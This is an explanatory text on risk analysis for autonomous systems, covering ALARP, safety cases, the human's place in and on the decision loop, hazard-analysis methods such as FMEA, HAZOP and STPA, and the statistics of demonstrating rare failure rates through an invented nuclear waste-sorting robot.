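# Risk Analysis of Autonomous Systems and the Safety Case for Human Involvement in Their Decisions

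## Hazard, risk and the human's place in an autonomous system

Risk analysis of autonomous systems is a branch of safety engineering that deals with machines that choose between actions without a person deciding for them. Analysts estimate what harm those choices could do, how likely the harm is, and which safeguards would reduce the risk to a level that regulators and the public will accept. One of the oldest safeguards is a person who approves the machine's actions, watches them, or takes over when they go wrong. Engineers can assess that person much as they assess a valve or an alarm, by asking how often the safeguard fails and how much harm it prevents. The vocabulary for this comes mostly from older hazardous industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and aviation.

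### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is the injury, death or damage that safety engineers want to prevent, such as a factory worker's hearing loss. A hazard is anything that can cause harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts objects, substances, phenomena and activities as possible hazards. Water on a staircase is a hazard because somebody could slip on it. Engineers who analyse machines often narrow the word to a state of the system that can lead to harm. In this sense, a robot arm moving at full speed while a technician stands within its reach is a hazard, even if it hits nobody.

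What counts as harm is partly a matter of choice. The US military's safety standard, which Hobbs and Li (2023) reproduce in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, puts a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, and a loss of $10 million or more in a single category, "catastrophic". Harm can also be indirect. In *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) note that a crash between driverless cars with nobody aboard may injure no one but still block an evacuation route or the way to a hospital.

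Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. HSE gives the example of a worker in Great Britain, whose chance of dying in an accident at work is below one in 100,000 a year. Many organisations use a matrix with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and read the risk level from the square where the two bands meet. This method is quick but coarse. In the table that Hobbs and Li reprint from NASA, the lowest band of likelihood runs from zero to 20%, so it covers both a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a million. An engineer can't use such a matrix to check whether the electronics in a civil aircraft meet the required catastrophic fault rate of around one in a billion per hour of flight.

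### Tolerable risk and ALARP

Tolerable risk is the level of risk that a regulator or operator accepts for a given benefit, as when a country accepts a small radiation dose to power-station staff in exchange for electricity. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects British nuclear sites, divides risks into three regions in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025). Unacceptable risks are too high even for people in the most dangerous trades, such as offshore fishing and mining. Broadly acceptable risks are everyday ones, such as those of crossing the road or taking a train, and tolerable risks lie between these two regions.

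Britain is still debating where to set these borders. For the public around a nuclear site, ONR has set the lower border for normal operation at a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The UK government, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), called that figure overly conservative, given that the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. In July, ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) proposed raising it to 0.1 millisieverts. It also proposed changing how the figure is used, so that inspectors would stop seeking further improvements below it and operators would not need to treat it as a target. ONR was then still waiting for the findings of a government panel on tolerability, and it planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. The border can rise fivefold without a change in any reactor because deciding what level is tolerable is a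 human judgment, which measurement can only inform.

British law also requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the standard reading, which comes from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

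ALARP can require a safety measure whose cost exceeds its benefit, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject, but nobody has fixed the exact ratio of cost to benefit at which the requirement ends. ONR cites John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested at a public inquiry that the cost might reach three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is higher. At a factor of three, an employer would have to pay up to £300,000 for a measure that averts £100,000 worth of expected injury to workers. In March 2026 the UK government announced that it would define gross disproportion in legislation.

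An operator can pass either test while failing the other. A risk may remain unacceptable after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, or it may be broadly acceptable before the operator has shown that nothing more is worth doing. So a machine that already meets its tolerable accident rate may still need a human check, if the check costs little and removes a worthwhile share of the remaining risk.

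### Layers of protection and the safety case

A layer of protection is a safeguard that can stop an accident even if the other safeguards fail. For example, a concrete wall can stop a robot whose software and speed limiter have both failed. Engineers usually want several independent layers, meaning that the failure of one does not make another more likely to fail. Two alarms that run on the same battery are not independent, because both stop working if the battery dies.

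HSE treats safeguards as barriers and warns its staff against demanding ever more of them. Staff can insist on an extra barrier only where its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A person who checks a machine's decisions is a barrier in this sense, so the operator must employ one unless the expense and delay are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether a checker is required therefore depends largely on the size of that reduction.

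A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a robot that moves drums in a nuclear store, it might include the claim that a dropped drum will not leak, supported by drop tests. British nuclear site licences require an adequate safety case, and ONR expects it to demonstrate that risks are ALARP. According to ONR's 2026 consultation, its main readers should be the operator's managers and plant staff. The same year, the UK government complained that safety cases had become excessively detailed and that consultancies wrote them to satisfy regulators. A long safety case can hide a weak step in the argument. If the argument relies on a person to catch a machine's errors, it needs evidence that the person will catch them, just as it needs evidence that a dropped drum will not leak.

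### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

Many machines run by themselves without being autonomous. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of machine. The white paper came from RAIN, a British research hub for robotics in the nuclear industry, and three of the paper's six authors worked at ONR.

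An automatic system reacts to inputs in ways its programmers fixed beforehand. An adaptive system uses feedback to adjust to its surroundings, usually to hold some quantity steady. A thermostat can be automatic, flicking a switch, or adaptive, adjusting the heating as the temperature changes, but neither counts as making a decision in the white paper. An autonomous system chooses among possible actions based on its goals and its picture of the situation, often with uncertain information.

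Their second example is a robot vacuum cleaner. An automatic one follows the same path around the room however dirty the floor is. An adaptive one spends longer on the dirtiest area. An autonomous one could do either, or not clean at all because someone in the house is asleep or the house will be empty tomorrow.

That last option gives a safety analyst more to examine. The automatic cleaner has only one path to check, but for the autonomous cleaner the analyst must also examine how the software chooses a course of action and what happens when its information about the house is wrong. The border between the kinds is not sharp, since a long enough list of fixed rules can produce behaviour that looks like choice. It is more useful to ask whether a person or the machine decides what happens next.

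Hobbs and Li, who work on aerospace control for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describe an autonomous system as one to which a human has delegated bounded authority. One bound is the operating envelope, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work safely. For road vehicles, this envelope is usually called the operational design domain, and it may be limited to certain streets, certain weather, or daylight.

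### In, on and out of the loop

A machine that controls something works in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. Hobbs and Li distinguish three positions a person can have in relation to that loop.

With a human in the loop, the machine does not act until a person approves. This suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a flight path, where the person has time to weigh the recommendation. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself and reports its status while a person watches and can intervene. Designers choose this where decisions come too fast for approval, or where not every decision needs it. Thieme and colleagues also mention systems built for high autonomy where legislation requires a human on the loop. With a human out of the loop, the machine may receive some initial guidance and then proceeds alone, which may be appropriate where regular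 communication is impossible.

Usage of the term "human-in-the-loop" varies. Luckcuck and colleagues apply it to remote control, in which an operator steers the robot continuously. This operator makes the decisions, whereas an approver reviews decisions that a machine has proposed, and the two can go wrong in different ways.

Scales of autonomy make finer distinctions. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the original one in 1978 for undersea vehicles under remote control. Its ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from level 0, with no automation of the driving, to level 5, at which the car can drive itself everywhere; at level 4 it does all the driving within its operational design domain. These scales describe how person and machine divide the work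 of deciding and acting. They are a handy shorthand for what a machine can do, but they describe the person's job much less well, because they suggest that each step up leaves the person with less to do and therefore with less that matters. The specialists whose discussions Thieme and colleagues summarise concluded that the levels are likely to oversimplify the human role at the upper end, where the person may have fewer tasks, but those tasks can demand far more attention and effort, and safety can depend on them.

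San Francisco's level 4 robotaxis still needed people. In June 2022, more than half a dozen of them stopped in the middle of a street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks, and 140 passengers waited seven minutes before an employee arrived to move it. Neither incident directly injured anyone. Stopping may not be safe when a vehicle blocks a streetcar or an ambulance, although engineers often treat a standstill as a vehicle's safe state, meaning a condition it can enter after a fault without causing harm.

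### Out of the cell but in the decision

Employers send robots into hazardous places to keep people out of them. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend that employers first automate the tasks most harmful to workers, even at greater expense. They also want operators to keep remote control as a backup. Many systems in hazardous places still act only with a person's approval.

Part of this tension disappears when people can make decisions from a safe place. Someone at a screen behind thick shielding, for example, can approve a robot's next move. But a remote operator may miss what a crew would feel and hear on board, as when supervising a ship from shore, a case from Thieme and colleagues. Waiting for approval also slows the machine to a human pace. And a robot that stops whenever its software's confidence is low may get stranded, and someone then has to go in to free it, exposing them to the hazard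 the robot was meant to keep people away from.

In an invented example, a robot in a sealed cell at a nuclear site sorts 10,000 items of radioactive waste a year into drums. A classifier, software that assigns each item to a category, picks the drum. Of these items, 100 are dangerous if they go into the wrong drum. A battery, for example, could start a fire among combustible waste. The hazard is a dangerous item in the wrong drum, and the harm is the fire and its effects on people nearby. The classifier misplaces 2% of the dangerous items, or two a year on average.

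The tolerable rate of dangerous misplacements at the hypothetical site is one in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. A misplacement could still happen in any single year, with a chance of about 1%, and a hundred such cells would together produce about one a year.

Two dangerous misplacements a year is 200 times the tolerable rate. The classifier's overall accuracy would not reveal this. If it sorted the other 9,900 items without a mistake, it would be right 99.98% of the time and still exceed the limit by the same factor. To meet the limit without other safeguards, it could misplace no more than one dangerous item in 10,000, but it now misplaces one in 50. If the classifier stays as it is, the safeguards between its choice and the closed drum, human or mechanical, must together stop at least 199 of every 200 dangerous misplacements.

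## Finding the hazards in a machine's decisions

A risk calculation can include the waste robot's two dangerous misplacements a year only because somebody first thought to count batteries in the wrong drum. Engineers call this earlier stage hazard identification. Many of their methods for it come from a time when they could trace most accidents to a broken part, but an autonomous machine can cause an accident even when every part is working.

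In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software used two signs to detect that the aircraft was on the ground: a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The crosswind brought one side down first, and the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. The wheel brakes therefore did nothing for four seconds and the reverse thrust for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. John Thomas (2018), a safety engineer at MIT, points out that the software operated exactly as its designers had intended. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

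A broken part no longer matches its specification, so an inspector can find it and a mechanic can replace it. At Warsaw a replacement computer would have behaved the same way, because the fault lay in the rule. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, distinguish "unreliable" from "unsafe". A waste robot whose motor seizes while its gripper is empty is unreliable but harmless. A robot can also run all year without a fault and still be unsafe, because it puts two batteries among combustible waste.

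### Starting from the parts: FMEA

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components and the ways each could fail. For each failure mode, they work out the causes, the effect on the rest of the system, and how someone would notice it. They then rate the failures, usually by severity and likelihood, and deal with the worst ones first. A version with a formal ranking is called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA).

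For the invented waste cell, an FMEA team would soon fill several pages with real hazards that the site's operators would want to know about. The gripper can lose pressure and drop an item. Radiation can darken the camera lens, so the classifier receives dim pictures. A position sensor can drift until the arm releases items over the neighbouring drum.

The team would probably give the classifier a row too, with "wrong output" as a failure mode. That row would be correct but nearly useless, because it does not identify which batteries the classifier mistakes for something else, or in what circumstances. The classifier misplaces 2% of the dangerous items while its computer is working perfectly. The method is just as poorly suited to a person who works with the robot. The analysts can either leave the person out or list them as another component that sometimes fails.

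### Starting from the intention: HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team goes through the design one section at a time and states what should happen there. It then pairs each relevant quantity with guide words from a fixed list, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than" and "late". For a pipe, the team might pair "no" with "flow" and consider what would stop the flow and what would happen next. For each plausible deviation, the team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards look weak.

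In the waste cell, one section to study is the step at which the classifier passes an item's category to the arm. With "no category", the arm is left waiting with an item in its grip. "Other than" covers a battery labelled as combustible waste. "Late" covers a hazard that an FMEA team could easily overlook. If the label for one item arrives when the arm already holds the next, every later item goes to the drum meant for the item before it, even though each label is right and no part has failed.

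HAZOP teams look for departures from the design intention, so they can miss an intention that was wrong from the start. Suppose none of the site's categories fits a plastic radiation meter with a battery sealed inside. The classifier labels it "plastic", as the designers intended, so the team has no deviation to record.

A HAZOP record can list people both as a cause, when an operator opens the wrong valve, and as a safeguard, when an operator responds to an alarm. These may be the same operator on the same shift. A team that lists causes and safeguards in separate columns can easily credit an operator with catching their own mistake, although the mistake and the response to the alarm are not independent.

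### Starting from the commands: STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works, because the parts interact unsafely. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. For example, air traffic control instructs the pilots, the pilots set the automatic brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels.

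In the third step, the analysts examine each command for four kinds of unsafe control action. A person or machine may fail to give a command that the situation requires, or may give one that causes a hazard. An otherwise safe command may come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and one that has a duration may stop too soon or last too long. Each entry must state the circumstances, because braking, for example, is necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits at least one of them, but a team can still fail to think of a particular command.

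The table applies the four kinds to the invented waste cell, assuming the site adds an operator who approves each placement from a screen outside.

| Kind of unsafe control action | The robot places an item | The operator approves a placement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A damaged battery stays on the sorting table | The operator leaves a correct proposal unanswered, and the battery stays on the table |
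| Given when it causes a hazard | A battery goes into the drum for combustible waste | The operator approves that drum for a battery |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The arm moves before the camera has covered the item's underside | The operator approves before the picture of the underside has loaded |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The gripper opens before it reaches the drum | Not applicable, because approval is a single click |

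In the last step, the analysts work backwards to loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give the unsafe command or why a correct command might have no effect. The controller may have broken down, its decision rules may be poor, it may have received an unsafe command from a higher-level controller, or its information about the situation may be false. At Warsaw, the software still registered the aircraft as airborne. In the waste cell, the team might start from "the operator approves the wrong drum for a battery" and find that the screen shows only a view from above. Even an operator with good eyesight and plenty of time would see only a plastic case, so training would not remove this cause, but a second camera would.

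The handbook treats people like any other controller. In its aircraft example, the crew should switch off the brake control unit if it misbehaves. They create a hazard if they fail to do so, possibly because their procedures omit this step, or if they switch it off when it is working normally and they need its anti-skid function. The crew are therefore both a safeguard and a source of error. But because STPA is a worst-case method, analysts cannot exclude an unsafe action by assuming that a pilot would step in. The analysis identifies how a human safeguard could fail, but provides no evidence of how often it works.

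STPA gives no likelihoods for machines either. An analyst could complete the table above without learning how often the robot misplaces a battery. The diagram also leaves out distances and other physical relationships, and Leveson and Thomas give the spread of fire as an example. This is a serious gap for the waste site, because a fire in one drum may reach the next.

Analysts have used the method well beyond aircraft. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the most advanced AI models and recommends it for both early designs and systems already in use. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found every scenario they found and many more, in less time and for less money. However, Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and a trial with people from the mining industry gave a more mixed result.

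### Four methods in three mines

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Queensland, compared how well four methods reveal the risks that arise between people and automated equipment. They were concerned about accidents such as a 2015 collision in which an autonomous haul truck hit a water cart and slightly injured its driver. They chose three kinds of operation: driverless haulage at a surface mine, an automated longwall machine that cuts coal underground, and a remotely controlled coal-processing plant. For each, they held a one-day workshop in 2021 in which eight or nine people from industry tried each method for about 75 minutes, ending with STPA.

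The programme also included FMECA, HAZID and SAfER, but not HAZOP. HAZID is a guided discussion in which experienced people list what could go wrong, with causes, consequences and controls. Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) starts from how people actually carry out a task. They may follow the procedure, copy a colleague, put the job off, or guess in a panic. The team considers what each strategy would lead to and whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate it. SAfER therefore allows for a person saving the situation by departing from the procedure, which most methods would record as an error.

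All four methods produced similar information, and no group finished a SAfER analysis in the time. Participants then rated the methods from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The differences in effectiveness are too small to show which method is best. Only 0.26 of a point separates the highest-rated method from the lowest, and each group's average on a question comes from two to five people, because the researchers had no follow-up survey from the haulage workshop. Participants also disagreed most about SAfER, the highest-rated method. (In this study, a higher "relative consensus" score means less agreement.) Hassall and colleagues thought that STPA might overtake SAfER with more data. The ratings measure what practitioners thought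 of a method after little more than an hour with it, and because the three operations were hypothetical, there was no accident record to show which hazards a team had missed.

Participants found HAZID familiar and easy, but one called it "very subjective" and another said it "relies on past experience", which a site with a new kind of robot lacks. They had trouble extending FMECA from equipment to human interactions. Few had encountered STPA before, and although they rated it the hardest to learn, they liked drawing the control diagram together because it got the team to agree on how the system worked. They valued SAfER for improving a design but did not quite regard it as risk assessment.

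Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough, and they proposed a combination for further research. A team would first draw an STPA-style diagram of the people and machines. It would then use HAZID for an existing system, or run an FMECA for a new one, analysing the commands in the diagram instead of the parts. In either case, the team would add a version of SAfER that also ranks the risks. This combination also seems sensible for the waste cell, where the gripper, the classifier and the operator fail in different ways.

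### Decisions without a person

None of these methods deals specifically with a machine's choice between options. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additions, especially where systems use machine learning to perceive and decide. Molloy and McDermid (2022) make a similar case for sensing in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, since a learned classifier can miss an object or report one that is not there.

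*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) proposes Decision Safety Analysis, which separates understanding from deciding. For example, determining whether there is an object in a car's path is understanding, and choosing what the car should do about it is deciding.

The analysts first list the features of the surroundings that matter to the task. They then identify each point where the system must make a decision, and list its options there. Next, they judge the outcome of every combination of the real state of the world, the system's estimate of that state, and the option it could choose. They treat the dangerous combinations as hazardous scenarios and look for a way to prevent each one.

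Osborne and colleagues tried this on robots that deliver packages inside a university building. A robot approaching a blind corner can carry on at the same speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. Carrying on is equally dangerous whether or not the robot has registered the corner, but if it has, the decision is at fault and better sensors would not help. A robot that registers a corner where there is none may stop suddenly, which can also be unsafe.

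The analysis produced 32 safety requirements. Three apply to the building's management system, which must, for example, enforce lower speeds near permanent blind corners. The team also ran a full HAZOP on the same robots, which filled 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This suggests that their method saves a lot of effort, but the same researchers carried out both analyses, and they studied only one type of robot in a building they could control. The method also depends on a complete description of the surroundings, because nobody can analyse a decision about a feature missing from that description.

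In the waste cell, an item may or may not contain a battery, and the classifier may or may not detect one. If the robot can choose the battery drum, the combustible drum or a tray for doubtful items, there are twelve combinations. Two of them put a battery into the combustible drum. In one, the classifier misses the battery, which is the familiar 2% error. In the other, the classifier detects the battery but the robot picks the wrong drum, perhaps because someone mistyped a table of drum numbers. Improving the classifier would not fix this second fault.

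Osborne and colleagues deliberately assume that nobody oversees the machine. They treat people as part of its surroundings, not as safeguards or as operators who make mistakes. The University of York has since made this kind of decision analysis a standard step in its safety guidance, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. In one of their examples, an autonomous insulin pump wrongly reduces a patient's dose, an error they note could be fatal if no clinician observed it. This makes the clinician a safeguard, but the example includes no analysis of whether a clinician would be watching.

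### Control shared between driver and car

ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in car electronics, lets engineers rate a hazard as less serious if the driver can probably keep control and avoid an accident. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that this lower rating becomes doubtful once the car does part of the driving, because the driver may not be paying close attention when something fails.

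Monkhouse's method extends STPA to such cars. The analyst breaks driving down into abilities such as keeping in lane, following other vehicles and avoiding obstacles. For each ability, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe. Each role can belong to the driver, the automation or both. The analyst then concentrates on the commands that driver and automation share, looking for conflicts between abilities as well as single unsafe commands.

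Monkhouse's main example is a highway assistant that steers and controls speed on multi-lane roads while the driver remains responsible for safety. In one scenario, something falls off the vehicle in front, and the driver steers around it while the assistant pulls the car back towards the middle of the lane. Each is doing its job correctly. In another, the driver has seen an obstacle far ahead, feels the wheel move, and assumes the assistant is avoiding the obstacle, when it is only correcting the car's position. A driver may also nudge the wheel by accident and switch the assistant off without noticing. She turns these scenarios into requirements. For the accidental nudge, engineers would specify how hard and for how long the driver must turn the wheel to switch the assistant off, and the car would have to make its current state obvious at all times.

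Of the methods in this section, Monkhouse's most fully treats the person as both a safeguard and a source of error, often within a few seconds. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel to prevent a collision may turn it too far and lose control of the car.

The method has not been shown to find more hazards than ordinary STPA. Monkhouse compared her analysis of the highway assistant with an earlier analysis of lane centring by other researchers. Their diagram contained more than 20 commands, while hers needed nine. But the earlier team had considered only malfunctions, so their results were not comparable with hers. She called the evaluation "somewhat inconclusive" and recommended trials in which a car maker's own engineers apply the method to a vehicle in development.

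### Two decision loops

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) model a machine that advises and a person who decides as paired loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. They look for hazards where information passes from one loop to the other.

The analysis has five steps. The analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side and mark every point where the two interact. They apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points, then make those failures specific to the application. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

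The general list comes from looking at a crossing in two ways. The first considers the machine's output: how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether it varies when the input stays the same, whether it changes sharply when the input changes slightly, how the machine handles and reports uncertainty, and how well it holds up near the edge of the operating envelope. The second considers the person's intent, since a person may use the output as the designer meant, or may misuse, abuse or disuse (ignore) it.

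Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented airport where an AI system recommends changes to the landing sequence. The example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed an opportunity to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the invented case, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and the controller can either accept the system's new sequence or work out another.

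One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. Larwood and colleagues find that this may happen because the traffic is close to the limits of what the system can handle, or because small changes in the data make the recommended sequence flip back and forth. After several baffling recommendations, the controller may start to ignore the system altogether, and then it is no help in an emergency. The controller may also accept a sequence without understanding it, which comes close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

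Designers can derive remedies from the trace. They can have the system warn when it nears its limits, although it may have trouble detecting those limits. They can also damp the output so that it changes only when the data have changed substantially. In the waste cell, damping would keep the label from switching back and forth between "battery" and "metal" as an item turns in the gripper.

This method starts from the machine's failures and traces how they lead to human mistakes, so it treats the air traffic controller mainly as someone who trusts the system too much or too little. The diagram includes the controller's power to reject a bad sequence, but Larwood and colleagues do not estimate how often a controller would use it. They have so far illustrated the method but not tested it. They suggest that operators' managers watch for unusual patterns of acceptance. These patterns would need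 careful interpretation, because a controller who accepts every recommendation may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped checking.

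## Estimating risk when failure rates are poorly known

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, but an operator also needs to estimate the risk from each hazard. For pumps and valves, engineers can often take failure rates from decades of maintenance records. A new classifier has no such records, and its most dangerous errors may be too rare for any affordable test to measure.

### Scenarios, frequencies and consequences

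In a quantitative risk assessment, analysts describe the scenarios that could lead to harm, then estimate how often each would occur and how much injury or damage it would cause. Thieme and colleagues report that the specialists at a 2022 workshop thought this approach should still work for autonomous systems.

One common tool is the event tree, which starts with a single unwanted event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The analyst gives each branch a probability, assuming that everything earlier on the path has happened, and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

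In the invented waste cell, the starting event is a battery in the drum for combustible waste, and for simplicity all of the two dangerous misplacements a year are of this kind. Suppose that one misplaced battery in 100 catches fire, that the drum's extinguisher fails in one fire out of ten, and that a fire it fails to put out spreads to other drums one time in four. With equally invented costs, the tree has four outcomes:

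| Outcome | Calculation | Times a year | Cost each time | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 2 × 0.99 | 1.98 | £1,000 | £1,980 |
| Extinguisher works | 2 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.018 | £50,000 | £900 |
| Fire destroys one drum | 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.0015 | £2 million | £3,000 |
| Fire spreads | 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.0005 | £100 million | £50,000 |

The worst outcome should happen about once in 2,000 years, yet it accounts for roughly 90% of the average cost. Its estimated frequency depends on the least certain number in the tree, the chance that fire spreads between drums. The site can test extinguishers, but measuring how often fire spreads would mean burning down several stores. If the chance of spreading is one in two instead of one in four, the average cost nearly doubles, from about £56,000 a year to £105,000.

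The branches may also be linked. A battery fire too fierce for the extinguisher to put out is more likely than most to spread to the next drum. The analyst therefore needs the chance of spreading for those fires, because an average over all drum fires would be too low.

The hypothetical site avoids some of this guesswork by setting its limit on misplacements, at 0.01 a year. Meeting that limit would divide every frequency in the table by 200. A spreading fire would then occur about once in 400,000 years, if the other estimates are right.

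The workshop participants were less confident about finding all the scenarios. Small changes in circumstances can make AI-based systems fail in many ways, and working through every combination may be nearly impossible. They also warned against relying only on past accidents, and suggested borrowing data from similar systems, such as the nuclear industry's long experience of monitoring plants from control rooms. Those data might help estimate how often the people in the waste cell make errors, but they would not give the classifier's error rate.

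### What error-free running can show

Suppose the supplier improves the classifier, and the site's operators want to know whether it now meets the target of one misplacement per 10,000 dangerous items. The simplest evidence would be a long run without an error.

If the classifier misclassifies each dangerous item with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting n dangerous items in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If the true error rate were higher than this bound, the classifier would get all n items right less than 5% of the time.

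The cell handles 100 dangerous items a year, so after one year without an error the bound is 3%. Such a year does not show that the classifier has improved, since the old one, with its 2% error rate, would have had a 13% chance of the same result. To bring the bound down to 0.0001, the site would have to process about 30,000 dangerous items without an error, which would take 300 years. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 items, or more than 470 years.

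The same difficulty affects all software that must hardly ever fail, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed with a Bayesian calculation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for as long again. To reach even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Strong prior confidence would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that confidence. In one of their examples, an observer can expect a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test only if they expected roughly that before the test.

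The required rate for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. A regulator may therefore have good reason to demand a rate that no test can demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) also found that measuring reliability this high would take exorbitant amounts of testing, even for software designed to tolerate its own faults.

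Fixing errors as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system in which engineers repaired each fault as they found it. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, and the remaining ones rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would give confidence that it had not. The site therefore can't simply carry over the waste cell's count of correct items when the supplier retrains the classifier.

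A developer's good record helps only a little. If all ten of its earlier projects met their targets, and nothing else is known, the same kind of Bayesian calculation gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing it, which is large when the target is one error in 10,000.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that doing so is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). He thought it unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards would probably not require it. A team that only followed a standard could therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

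Modest rates are much easier to demonstrate. The waste site could show an error rate below 1% with 300 dangerous items, three years' supply. This is a strong reason to divide a demanding target among several safeguards, provided engineers can show that the safeguards fail independently.

### What a purpose-built test set adds

The site's engineers could collect 30,000 dangerous items, or make realistic dummies, and run them through the cell in a few months instead of waiting for batteries to arrive in the waste.

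Such a test set would expose a bad classifier quickly. A classifier that misplaces 2% of dangerous items has about a 95% chance of making at least one error in the first 150 such items. The engineers can also include many crushed, dirty or half-hidden batteries and see which ones the classifier gets wrong. They could use these results to improve the classifier even if the results gave no reliable overall error rate.

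Passing the test is harder to interpret, because the 3/n bound assumes that the test items are independent and typical of what the cell will receive. Suppose the engineers photograph 300 batteries from 100 angles each, producing 30,000 pictures. If the classifier tends to recognise a battery from every angle or from none, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent items would, and the bound is closer to 1%. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A classifier that scores perfectly on one site's waste may therefore do worse on another's.

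The most serious gap comes from items that nobody thought to include in the test, such as the plastic radiation meter with a battery sealed inside. Suppose these meters make up 1% of the dangerous items and the classifier misses every one. It could get all 30,000 test items right and still misplace one dangerous item in 100 in operation, which is 100 times the target. Adding more ordinary batteries to the test would not reveal the problem, but opening and sorting a sample of real waste by hand might, if the sample is large enough to contain a few meters.

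### Grading a hazard without a failure rate

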